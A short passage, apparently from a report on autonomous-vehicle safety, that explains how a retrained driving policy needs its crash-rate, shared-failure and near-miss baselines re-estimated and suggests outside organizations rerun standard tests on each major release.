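If the update retrains the driving policy, engineers have to repeat the crash-rate and shared-failure estimates in addition to testing with school buses. They also have to set new baselines for near misses and shield interventions. An outside organization could rerun a standard test, such as the one Liu and colleagues used on Autoware.Universe, on each major release.
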